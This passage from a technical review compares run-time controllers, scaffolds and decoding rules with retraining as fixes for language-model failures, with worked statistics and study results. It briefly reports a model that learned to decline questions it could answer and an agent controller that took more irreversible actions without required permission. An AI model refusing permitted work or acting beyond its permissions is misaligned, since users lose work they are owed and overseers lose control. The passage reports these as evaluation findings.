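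With 4,000 dialogues in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to 0.2 to 1.8 points. The controller is now measurably worse than retraining, but not unacceptably worse, because the whole interval is within the margin. If the true difference is 1 point, a trial of 4,000 dialogues would establish non-inferiority only about two times in three. An 80% chance takes about 5,500 dialogues, or about 1,400 if the fixes are equally good and disagree just as often. Testing both fixes on the same dialogues also narrows the interval. With 1,000 separate dialogues for each fix, the interval would be −1.0 to 3.0 points.

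The controller's failure rate is 6%, with an interval of roughly 4.7% to 7.6%. If the target is a failure rate of at most 8%, the whole interval is below it, so the controller meets the target and retraining is unnecessary, even if the retrained model fails less often.

The choice of margin can determine whether two models count as equivalent. Yaron and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned model, which scored 72.7% accuracy, with GPT-4o, a much larger model that scored 73.5%. Their equivalence test required the difference to lie within the margin in both directions. The models passed with a margin of 5 points but failed with a margin of 3, because the data were compatible with a gap of up to 4.1 points. Yaron and colleagues justify the wider margin partly by how much GPT-4o's score varied in the study itself. A developer should write the margin down before the trial so that the results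 can't influence it.

### Sham controllers and equal numbers of attempts

A controller can reduce failures for reasons unrelated to its design. For example, a ledger of the user's wishes also makes the prompt longer, changes its layout and puts new text just before the model's answer. The developer can test whether the recorded wishes cause the improvement by inserting a sham ledger with the same length, headings and number of entries, but with entries unrelated to the user's current request.

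For controllers that put worked examples in the prompt, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length as the control. The study examined how far such examples shift a model's internal signals and whether larger shifts go with worse answers. On one task, after the researchers used random text to separate the examples' content from their length, larger shifts went with greater benefit from the examples (correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). The control requires one extra pass through the model per test item, a small addition to the experiment.

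Extra attempts are another hidden advantage. If each output has a 20% chance of success, coverage rises to 59% with four outputs, so a controller that asks for four drafts could look about three times as good as a single draft even if its instructions were useless. The unmodified and retrained models should therefore also get four attempts each, with the same method of choosing among them. A matched budget gives every condition equal run-time resources. It excludes the one-off cost of training, which the developer should report separately.

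### A placebo-controlled study of self-repair

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used both kinds of control to study self-repair, in which a model sees its failed program and tries again. The study tested three frozen code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, on two standard sets of short Python tasks. It included only hard cases, which were pairs of a model and a task where none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. There were 512 hard cases. İşcan took up to 60 for each combination of model and task set, then dropped one because its prompt was too long, which left 290.

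Each arm got four new attempts per case. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the visible tests and a further set that no prompt ever showed. The arms differed in what the model saw besides the task:

| Added to the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected solution | 23 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
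| The failed program, the instruction and the failed tests | 26 |
| The failed program, the instruction and generic advice (the sham) | 11 |
| The failed program and the instruction | 8 |

The sham feedback contained the same program and the same number of bullet points as the real feedback, and its prompts were almost the same length on average (1,476 characters against 1,483). The model solved 22 cases only with the real feedback and 7 only with the sham (p = 0.004). So on these cases, the difference came from the facts about which tests failed, not from the prompt's layout.

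Yet the real feedback did no better than resampling with no feedback. Each solved 26 cases, including 20 that the other missed. Showing the failed program without the facts was clearly worse than resampling. It solved 7 cases that resampling missed, and missed 25 that resampling solved. The instruction to correct the solution was apparently not the main reason, because a follow-up arm that added only this instruction still solved 23 cases. The failed program itself is the most likely cause, perhaps because it draws the model back towards the same mistake. But including it also tripled the length of the prompt, and İşcan did not test irrelevant code of the same length.

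Using only one control would have been misleading, because the feedback looks valuable compared with the sham but ineffective compared with resampling. The test results did help, but they only made up for harm that the failed program or the longer prompt had done. A developer who can resample therefore has little reason to use this feedback.

The tie at 26 doesn't establish that feedback and resampling are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, which is wide when the success rate is only 9%. With the 2-point margin from the booking example, this result wouldn't show that either method is non-inferior to the other.

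İşcan then looked for a group of cases where feedback might do better. In the 109 cases whose best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests but not all, feedback had solved 10 more than resampling. Six follow-up controllers targeted this group. The numbers below are net gains, meaning cases only the controller solved minus cases only the comparison solved.

| Controller | Cases | Net gain over resampling | Net gain over its sham |
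|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice among several kinds of prompt | 46 | +3 | −1 |
| Failed tests presented as constraints | 109 | +3 | no result |
| Failed program plus failed tests | 69 | +6 | +1 |
| Record of what the failed program did when run | 69 | +3 | +1 |
| Reversal of the program's mistaken assumptions | never triggered | – | – |
| Competing hypotheses learned from past runs | could not run | – | – |

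None of these gains is statistically significant. The lead of 10 cases shrank to 6 when İşcan tested the same feedback on fresh outputs, and the sham accounted for nearly all of that. The count of six failed controllers is also generous, because one never ran, another found nothing to act on in 24 failed programs, and the one that presented tests as constraints had fewer cases than its plan required. Only three of the six had both comparisons.

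The main result also has limits. When İşcan repeated the experiment on 60 other cases, real and sham feedback gave different outcomes in only four, of which the sham solved three and the real feedback one. That is too few to settle anything. The study used one prompt template per arm, very small models and only tasks on which those models had already failed eight times. Larger models may make better use of test results. The study also counted a case as solved if any of four attempts worked, which measures coverage, and a deployed system would still have to pick the right attempt. With blind resampling, at least one attempt passed the visible tests in 42 cases, but an attempt passed both the visible and hidden tests in only 26 of them. İşcan registered the plan only in his own version-control system and has not published the data, so an independent replication would be valuable.

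*Falsification, Not Exposure* suggests that doing better than resampling may take retraining or a different kind of search. Its experiment had no retrained arm, so it cannot support the part about retraining. A follow-up, İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026), included one. It trained adapters for small code models on information about their errors, and trained sham adapters on the same kind of material with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. With four attempts per case, the real adapter solved 8 cases, the untouched model 8 and the sham adapter 10. A prompt with the error information solved 10 of 40 cases, while its sham solved 12. These counts use only the visible tests, and İşcan does not claim equivalence. Still, they show why retraining needs a sham as much as a controller does. If the real adapter had solved 10 cases and there had been no sham, readers could easily have credited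 the error information.

İşcan makes this a rule, requiring a fix to do better than both the untouched model and a sham of the same form. A fix that beats only the untouched model may still be useful, but its designer's explanation of why it works has no support.

### Repairs and new errors

A fix can lower the overall failure rate while making many previously correct answers wrong. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that uses a frozen model to answer questions about an organisation's policies, such as whether a proposed use of data is allowed or needs human review. The system includes a rule-based program that reads the relevant policy text and can overrule the model's decision. Adding this program raised accuracy on 600 test tasks from 53.8% to 61.2%.

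The program changed 401 of the 600 decisions to get that gain of 7.3 points. It corrected 181 wrong decisions (about 65% of the model's errors), made 137 right decisions wrong (about 42% of its correct decisions) and replaced 83 wrong decisions with other wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many decisions the program changed.

The effect also varied greatly by type of task:

| Task (150 each) | Without the program | With the program |
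|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100.0% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The correct decision on every conflict task was "needs review", so a program that always sends conflicts to a human gets them all right. On the remaining tasks, the program lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that such rules should apply only where the policy is explicit, and their results support this. They also acknowledge that these 600 tasks are not a fresh test. Nobody trained the model on them, but the developers had studied the system's errors on them while designing the program. For a controller, that is equivalent to training on the test set, so accuracy could be lower on new tasks.

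The balance between repairs and new errors depends on how often the model fails to begin with. If the model fails at a rate f, and the controller repairs a share r of the failures and spoils a share k of the successes, the new failure rate is

f(1 − r) + (1 − f)k.

The controller helps only if f · r is greater than (1 − f) · k, where f is the model's failure rate, r is the share of failures the controller repairs, and k is the share of successes it spoils. With the repair and spoiling rates from *Policy-as-Skill*, the model must be wrong more than 39% of the time. The condition is much harder to meet for a rare failure. If a model keeps the old date in 5% of dialogues, a controller that repairs 80% of those failures and spoils only 5% of the successes raises the failure rate to 5.75%. Retraining can also spoil successes, so the same condition applies to it.

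These counts only cover the tasks in the test set. Retraining may also make the model worse at other tasks. Varshney and Yadav's retrained model, for example, lost 6.5 points on general instruction following. The developer should therefore test the retrained model on unrelated tasks, and do the same for a controller that stays on for every request. If a program turns the controller on only for certain requests, the developer should test the two together and measure how often the program turns the controller on by mistake.

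### Copying a run and continuing it both ways

A controller would spoil fewer successes if it stepped in only when that would help. Many controllers try to do this by watching an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) and stepping in when it seems likely to fail. But stepping in doesn't always help an agent that is likely to fail. Suppose two booking agents each have an 80% chance of ending up with the wrong date. One is still searching, so a reminder would probably prevent the mistake. The other has already bought a ticket it can't return, so a reminder can't change the outcome.

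Ordinary records of past runs can't tell these situations apart, because they show only what happened after the action that the agent took. Branching designs supply the missing outcome. The researcher copies a run up to some point, then continues one copy with the intervention and another without it. The benefit of intervening at that point is

expected result with the intervention − expected result without it.

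A prediction of failure covers only the second term.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested two small frozen models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. From copies of the same point in a task, they compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, the expert was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Both kinds of case occurred all along the risk scale, so no risk threshold could separate them.

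They then trained the same type of predictor on the same 26 features of the run and changed only what it had to predict. They judged the resulting decisions by regret, the average amount by which a decision falls short of the best branch. Regret was 0.513 when the predictor was trained to estimate failure and 0.094 when it was trained to estimate how well the intervention would turn out. Better calibration of a risk score, so that a stated 70% risk means failure 70% of the time, did not help. One standard correction cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318, because the correction rescales the scores without changing their order.

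Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, in which the controller could hand a task to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and had a 37% success rate. One trained on the outcomes of the branches handed over 35% and had a 45% success rate, higher than the 40% achieved by handing over every task.

The advantage varies by task. Regret fell by 0.396 in the main ALFWorld comparison, but by only 0.076 in a simulation of science experiments, 0.029 on school mathematics and 0.019 on questions that combine several documents, where the reduction could be due to chance. In the mathematics and document tasks, the intervention was the same model checking its own answer, which often helps little even when well timed. In the live test, the better controller's score, which counts costs and penalises failure, was only 0.03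 higher than if it had quit every task immediately. Zhang and colleagues also can't tell how much of the live gain came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit.

An intervention that helps once may do harm when a controller repeats it. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied runs in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use software tools and talk to a user. At 1,036 points, they forced the agent to take each available type of action, such as asking the user, searching or making an irreversible change, and then let it continue freely. They used the 3,115 resulting outcomes to train a controller that chooses the next type of action for a frozen agent.

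When the controller stayed on throughout, it intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the agent's benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.071. When a rule returned control to the agent after the controller made the same choice three times in a row, the controller intervened at 23% of points and raised the score by 0.034. This could happen because each outcome in the training data shows the effect of one forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the data don't show the effect of ten forced actions in a row.

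Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified agent twice and compared it with itself, a simple check that any trial of this kind can copy. The two runs differed by 0.007, so the gain of 0.034 is larger than the noise from running the system again. On new families of tasks, the average gain with the same model was 0.022, and its interval includes zero after allowing for similar tasks within a family. They also could not show that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often. The schedule serves as a sham treatment, so without a clear lead over it there is little evidence that the controller's judgement produced the gain. Serious errors (irreversible actions without the required permission) also became more common in every evaluation of the improved controller that reported them.

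One copy per action may not be enough to identify the best action. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points (48%). For Zhang and colleagues, it changed at only 4% of the points they repeated in ALFWorld and 8% in the science simulation. A developer can check how often the best action changes by repeating some branches before collecting the rest.

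The same method can compare a controller with retraining. For the booking assistant, the developer would copy each dialogue just after the user changes the date, then continue it with the original model, with the controller and with the retrained model. All three start from the same history, so earlier differences can't affect the comparison. However, the copied dialogues contain only situations that the original model reaches. A retrained model might rarely reach them because it confirms dates earlier, or it might make new mistakes before the user changes the date. The method can therefore show what each fix does at a given point in a dialogue, but the developer still needs complete dialogues to measure the failure rate.

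## Experiments with prompts, programs and decoding rules against fine-tuning

Studies often test a controller or a retrained model, but not both. Researchers have tried both approaches to fix the loss of accuracy that occurs when a user explains a task over several messages instead of one.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this failure in 15 language models. They took 600 instructions for six tasks, such as writing Python functions and solving school mathematics problems, and split each one into pieces. One problem is to work out when Jay will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives one fact per message. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user.

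The models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a single message that listed all its pieces, and a conversation that revealed the pieces one by one. With the list, the models scored 95.1% as high as with the original on average, so the rewording did little harm. In the conversation, they scored 39% lower than with the original on average, even though they could answer several times during the conversation and any correct answer counted. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction over just two messages was enough to lower scores.

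Laban and Hayashi describe the drop mainly as a loss of reliability. For each instruction, they compared a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) with its score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Best-run scores fell by 16% in conversation, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled. On four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so a large gap means that the model solved the same problem in some runs and failed in others. The frozen models could therefore often produce the right answer, which makes this failure a good candidate for a controller.

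One likely cause is that models propose a full solution before they have all the facts and then rely on it too much. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They replaced its earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length and kept the user's messages unchanged. The model's predictions for the final answer then moved closer to those it makes after reading the complete instruction, so the model's own earlier text causes part of the damage.

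### Repeating the user's messages or removing the model's

Laban and Hayashi tried two controllers on two frozen models. Recap adds a final message that repeats all the pieces, and Snowball repeats the earlier pieces in every new message. The table gives average scores on four tasks. The experiment did not include a retrained model for comparison.

| What the model reads | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
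| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over a conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The conversation with Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| The conversation with Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss (44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o), and Snowball recovered less (31% and 18%). Laban and Hayashi point out that Recap is unrealistic because there is no way to know in advance which message will be the user's last. They conclude that models should be able to handle such conversations without help from a program.

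But Laban and Hayashi's results suggest a better controller. Recap's final message is the same list of pieces that scores 84.4 on its own, and only the preceding conversation differs. At every turn, a program could send the model all the user's messages so far as a fresh request, without the model's earlier replies. It would not need to know which message was the last. If it scored as well as the list alone, it would recover 93% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 94% for GPT-4o. Laban and Hayashi did not test this program, and it could recover less in practice because real users' messages are messier than the list. It would still be easy to try before any retraining.

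This program would cause problems in other conversations. A user who says "book the second one" is referring to a reply the program has deleted. If a user asks for Thursday and later for Friday, both days stay in the list, so the booking assistant would still need a ledger or some other way to tell which day is current.

Changing the decoding rule helped less. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. With the original instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation the gap fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and for GPT-4o-mini it didn't fall (49.8 before and 51.0 after). Some of this variation came from the simulated user, which worded the messages differently each time. But a gap of around 30 points remained even when the user's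 temperature was also zero.

Other controllers keep the whole conversation and add to it. *SeDT* (2026) labels each earlier message with a relevance score and shows the labelled history to the model at the final turn. This improved all three models, raising average performance by up to 37.7%. *ReIn* (2026) deals with cases where a developer can change neither the weights nor the system prompt. It looks for likely errors in the dialogue and starts a suitable recovery step, but it depends on the developer also defining recovery tools.

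A controller's benefit can also depend on the rest of the system. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the Recap and Snowball experiments with systems that search for information before they answer. With three search methods, repeating the user's messages recovered 92% to 123% of the loss (a figure above 100% means the system did better than with the complete instruction). Repetition helped only when the repeated text worked well as a search query.

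Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the failure is a breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of ability. The high scores on the single-message list support this view. But even a model that has the ability can benefit from training to use it more often.

### Retraining models on the same failure

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to discourage early guesses. In most of the training conversations, they rewarded the model for a correct final answer. In a tenth of the conversations, the simulated user withheld some facts, and they rewarded the model only if it declined to answer. Training began with complete problems and moved on to longer conversations as the model's rewards rose.

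Training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in conversation over four tasks from 50.6% to 60.6%. The original model averaged 80.9% when a single message listed all the pieces, so training recovered about a third of the accuracy lost in conversation, and about 60% on mathematics alone. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined to answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

Whether retraining helped depended on the training method. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. They scored each version by dividing its accuracy in conversation by its accuracy with the list. This ratio was 62.6% for the original model, 62.7% after fine-tuning and 75.1% after reinforcement learning. Someone who had tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that retraining doesn't work.

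Training on too many unanswerable questions also did harm. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, raising their proportion from a tenth to a half increased correct refusals from 68.4% to 92.8%, but the share of accuracy the model kept in conversation fell from 71.9% to 27.4%. It had learned to decline questions it could have answered. The study did not test a controller, not even a prompt telling the original model to wait until it has enough information.

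Lin and colleagues, who ran the test with neutral acknowledgements, trained Qwen3-8B to give the same answer after a conversation as after a complete instruction. They used two copies of the model. The copy in training reads the conversation and writes a final answer. The frozen copy reads the complete instruction and, at each point in that answer, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the average, over the tokens of the answer, of

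KL(trained copy after the conversation, frozen copy after the complete instruction).

This raised accuracy on cut-up mathematics problems from 65.9% to 82.5% and left accuracy on complete problems at 90.2%. Although the training conversations were all about mathematics, the combined score over six kinds of task rose by 32% relative to the original model. The rival methods were all other ways of training. *MAIGO* (2026) has a similar design, in which the reference copy receives the user's messages without the model's earlier replies.

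In both designs, the target comes from the original model given cleaner input, which a controller could also provide. Training transfers the effect of that controller into the weights. This is useful if no program can write a clean instruction at run time, because training needs clean instructions only for the training examples, and the researchers already have those. But the results also show that the original weights were good enough once the input was clean. The original Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% on complete problems, higher than the 82.5% that the retrained model reached in conversation.

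*Found in Conversation* (2026) compares retraining with four run-time interventions. The models it tested lost at least 31% of their performance in conversation, and retraining recovered 75% to 100% of that loss. Retraining changed accuracy on single-message tasks by no more than 4.4 points in the four models with at least 7 billion weights, but the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost 7.6 points on tasks given as listed pieces. The run-time interventions helped only slightly or made performance worse, which the paper takes as confirmation that run-time methods alone are insufficient.

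That is good evidence that retraining was better than those four interventions, but it doesn't show that every controller would do worse than retraining. A program can build the single-message list from the user's own messages, and models do well on the list. This approach might still work less well than retraining for small models, which are more sensitive to wording. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, three of the weaker models scored 86% to 92% as high on the list as on the original instruction. The retrained models in *Found in Conversation* reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance. These figures are close enough that a developer would need to test both fixes on the same model.

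### How "Lost with a Map" edits a database query

Deleting the model's earlier replies would not fix the booking assistant's old date, because the user's own messages contain it. Dokme and Heck's controller edits the query instead. It uses a simple linear formula to estimate the probability that each possible search condition belongs in the query. The controller adds a missing condition if this probability is above 0.70 and proposes removing an existing one if it is below 0.50. Between those values, it keeps the model's choice.

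Further checks limit the damage from a wrong estimate. The controller keeps a condition if the user's words still support it. If an edited query would be invalid, the system runs the model's original query instead.

Dokme and Heck tested five frozen models on 1,000 user goals each. The table gives the average results for the main arms. A "draft" is the query that the main model writes before any correction.

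| System | Goals reached | Fully correct queries | Correct drafts kept | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Main model prompted to list the user's wishes, with ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Separately trained tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Queries built from the true record of the user's wishes | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – |

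The controller does better than the tracker because it leaves correct drafts alone. Both repaired about 40% of the wrong drafts, but the tracker spoiled about a third of the correct ones because it reconstructs the user's wishes from scratch each time. The controller's estimates also mattered. In a replay of recorded dialogues from two of the models, 70.8% and 64.0% of its queries were correct, compared with at most 58.6% and 50.9% for versions with shuffled or random estimates.

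The experiment can't show whether the controller is as good as retraining the main model, because the only other trained system it tests is the tracker, a separate and much smaller model that learned from the same labelled dialogues as the controller. The tracker's score shows how well a small specialised model can keep track of what the user wants. A model with 7 billion weights might learn the same job much better, or it might learn it equally well and become worse at talking to the user. Dokme and Heck say they deliberately left out every method that changes the main model's weights, because they wanted to know how far the model could recover without such changes.

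The last row of the table shows that even with nearly perfect queries, the systems reached the user's goal in only 42.3% of conversations, since the main model still chose the subject of each search and everything after the query stayed the same. Dokme and Heck caution that this figure is not a strict ceiling. But better queries would probably not be enough to reach a target of 60%, so a developer with that target would have to improve the rest of the system with another controller or by retraining.

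The controller also worked much better on some errors than on others. Dokme and Heck sorted missing search conditions by what the model's signals showed:

- In some cases the signals indicated that the condition belonged in the query, and the model did not favour a wrong value, but it left the condition out anyway. The controller restored 83.3% of these.
- In others the signals also indicated the condition, but the model favoured a wrong value. The controller restored only 13.1% of these.

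Confusion between values is harder to fix and more closely resembles the stale-date error. Dokme and Heck built pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue about which one was current. Qwen-7B chose correctly in both dialogues for 2.7% of the pairs and Llama-70B for 72.1%. Because different weights can greatly reduce confusion on the same input, retraining is worth testing for this kind of error. However, the models differ in size as well as training, so the result doesn't show that retraining the smaller model would be enough.

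The overall gain did not depend on the simulated user's artificial language. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote every user message in more natural wording, the gain in goals reached was 10.0 points, compared with 9.9 for the original wording. On 4,490 turns from dialogues written by people, the controller raised the share of correct queries by 15.8 points and made a correct query wrong on about 1% of turns. This test did not run the queries, so it did not measure whether users would have reached their goals.

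### Making malformed output impossible

Some failures concern only the form of an output, such as a missing bracket or a search condition that the database doesn't have. A decoding rule can make them impossible. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

new(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens), if t is permitted.

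A decoding rule that enforces the format guarantees well-formed output, provided the model has enough tokens to finish. Retraining alone can't guarantee this when a system samples its tokens, because softmax always gives malformed outputs some probability.

The rule can change the content of the answer as well as its form. Suppose the booking assistant must output the bare name of a day. Without the rule, the model would write "next Friday" 60% of the time, "Friday" 10% and "Thursday" 30%. The rule forbids "next", which leaves "Friday" and "Thursday" in a ratio of 10 to 30. The system now outputs "Thursday" 75% of the time, although 70% of the model's answers would have meant Friday without the rule. Explaining the format in the prompt, or fine-tuning on examples in the right format, could prevent this by making the model write "Friday" instead of "next Friday".

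Enforcing a format one token at a time also distorts how often the model gives each valid answer. Suppose the format requires a three-letter abbreviation, and the model starts with "Thu" half the time and "Fri" half the time. Without the decoding rule, it would stop after "Thu" in 2% of cases and otherwise continue to "Thursday", while it would stop after "Fri" in 50% of cases. If a program drew complete outputs and discarded the invalid ones, 96% of the remaining answers would be "Fri". The decoding rule forces a stop after either abbreviation, so it returns each half the time. Redrawing until an output is valid preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid answers, but it takes an average of nearly four draws per answer in this example.

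A valid output can still be wrong, since "Thursday" fits the format as well as "Friday" does. Dokme and Heck measured the effect of fixing the form alone by removing illegal conditions from the models' queries. This gave 44.5% fully correct queries, compared with 31.8% for the main models alone and 62.1% for the full controller. Fixing the form helped, but most queries still had missing or wrong conditions.

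A strict format can also rule out the best response. If the user has said only "Friday" and it is unclear which Friday they mean, a format with only a date field forces the assistant to guess. Early guesses are one cause of model errors in long conversations. The developer can add a field for missing information, but the model then has to detect when to use it.

### When the program does the task itself

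A larger program can change much more than the form of an answer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote programs, called scaffolds, around weaker ones. The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. It answered questions about what characters in short descriptions know, believe and want. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote a scaffold and revised it after seeing the errors. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks. They did not test a retrained GPT-5.4-mini.

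| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, a stronger model, alone | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold, average of 57 runs | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best of those scaffolds | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |

Much of this accuracy came from the programs. In the best run, ordinary code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without GPT-5.4-mini. The whole system got about 91% right, so the code must have correctly answered at least three-quarters of the full set, even if the model made no mistakes on the rest. In another run the code answered every question and still got 87.9% right, so replacing GPT-5.4-mini with any other model would not have changed the score.

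The share of questions that code could answer depended on the benchmark. Many questions in BigToM, one of the four, depend on whether a character saw something change, which a program can often tell from the wording. Code answered about 94% of BigToM questions on average, but only about 36% of those in MuMA-ToM, where the characters' goals have to be worked out from free-form dialogue. Every scaffold also put the answer in the right format, but average accuracy ranged from 0.563 to 0.875 depending on which model built the scaffold, so correct formatting can't explain most of the gain.

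Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolding mainly recovers ability that the weaker model already has but doesn't use reliably. That may be true when the program gives the model a clearer question, but it can't be true of answers the model did not write. Running the same scaffold with random answers in place of the model's would be one way to tell these cases apart. If accuracy hardly fell, the program would account for nearly all of it.

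If a developer's questions always have the same structure, it matters little whether the model or the code answers them. If the target were 0.90 on these four benchmarks, the best scaffold would meet it and retraining would be unnecessary. But code that relies on a benchmark's sentence patterns may fail when users phrase things differently. A test set drawn from the same benchmarks would not reveal this failure, so the developer would need to test with new questions from another source.

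Scaffolds also did more harm when the model was already good. Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 0.761 alone and 0.871 on average with a scaffold. Almost all of that gain came from BigToM. The scaffolds lowered Gemini's accuracy in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's in the matching 20. A developer could limit the harm by using the scaffold only for the kinds of question that the model answers badly without it.

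### Retraining a large model to correct small mistakes

Fixed code can take over less of the work when a model does free-form tasks on a computer. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) of Abacus.AI studied models that do software engineering over many steps. These models often reason well but fail because of a few small mistakes, such as repeating a step that has already failed or declaring a task finished while a requirement is still unmet. The researchers retrained Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, to avoid such mistakes.

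Sandha and colleagues wanted to change a model's actions without changing its reasoning. They trained an adapter to make good actions more likely, where an action is a tool call or the decision to end a turn. For the reasoning text before each action, they only added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. They report that the model kept its general abilities, including instruction following. Versions that had moved further from the original weights solved fewer of the benchmark's tasks.

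Saving the model for use can erase a change this small. Developers usually add an adapter's numbers to the original weights and store the result with limited precision, so each stored weight can change only in steps. If the adapter changes a weight by less than half a step, the weight rounds back to its old value. Here the median change was 1.5% of a step, and only 2.6% of the weights that the adapter covered had a change of at least half a step. Measured by overall size, about a third of the update survived in the standard 16-bit version of the model, while 93% of it was lost in a more compressed version.

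Sandha and colleagues solved this by rounding the weights at every step of training. This let them measure errors on the exact weights that users would run, and the part of the learned change that survived rounding was useful. They also trained an ordinary adapter on the same data with the same objective and learning rate. After rounding, it kept the same share of its update but lost most of its benchmark gain.

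A developer who tried only the ordinary adapter might have concluded that retraining barely helps with this failure. A failed attempt at retraining is therefore weak evidence, just as a failed prompt is. Before drawing a conclusion from failed retraining, a developer should test the stored model that users will run and check how much its weights have changed.

The 8.4-point gain shows that targeted retraining can work on a large model. To find out whether it was necessary, a developer would have to test the original model with a scaffold aimed at the same mistakes. A scaffold can easily reject a command that has just failed in the same situation, or run the available tests before accepting a task as finished. Enforcing a requirement that no test covers would be harder, and retraining might have its clearest advantage there.

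## Experiments with repeated sampling against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often greatly improves a model's first answer to a mathematics or programming problem. To find out whether the training taught the model anything new, researchers let the original model try each problem many times. If one of its answers is right, the original model could already produce a right answer, and training may only have made it more frequent. In these experiments, the reward comes from a program that compares the answer with a key or runs the code against tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

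### Counting successes among k samples

The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right. It is an estimate of coverage. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c right ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that k samples chosen at random are all wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are right and k is 3, the fraction is 56/120, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The score for a test set is the average over its problems.

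Suppose the original model has a 0.1 probability of solving any given task in one sample, while the trained model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one sample per task, the original model scores 0.10 and the trained model scores 0.60. With nine samples the original model takes the lead, 0.61 to 0.60, and this change of lead is called a crossing. With 64 samples it leads by 0.999 to 0.60. Training has therefore helped a user who wants one answer, but a user who can check 64 would be better off with the original model.

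### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six sets of mathematics problems to compare Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the original models overtook them on all six sets as k increased. The largest k was 128 for most sets and 1,024 for two sets of competition problems. On the Minerva set, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures gave similar curves.

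In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it at several points. The table gives percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
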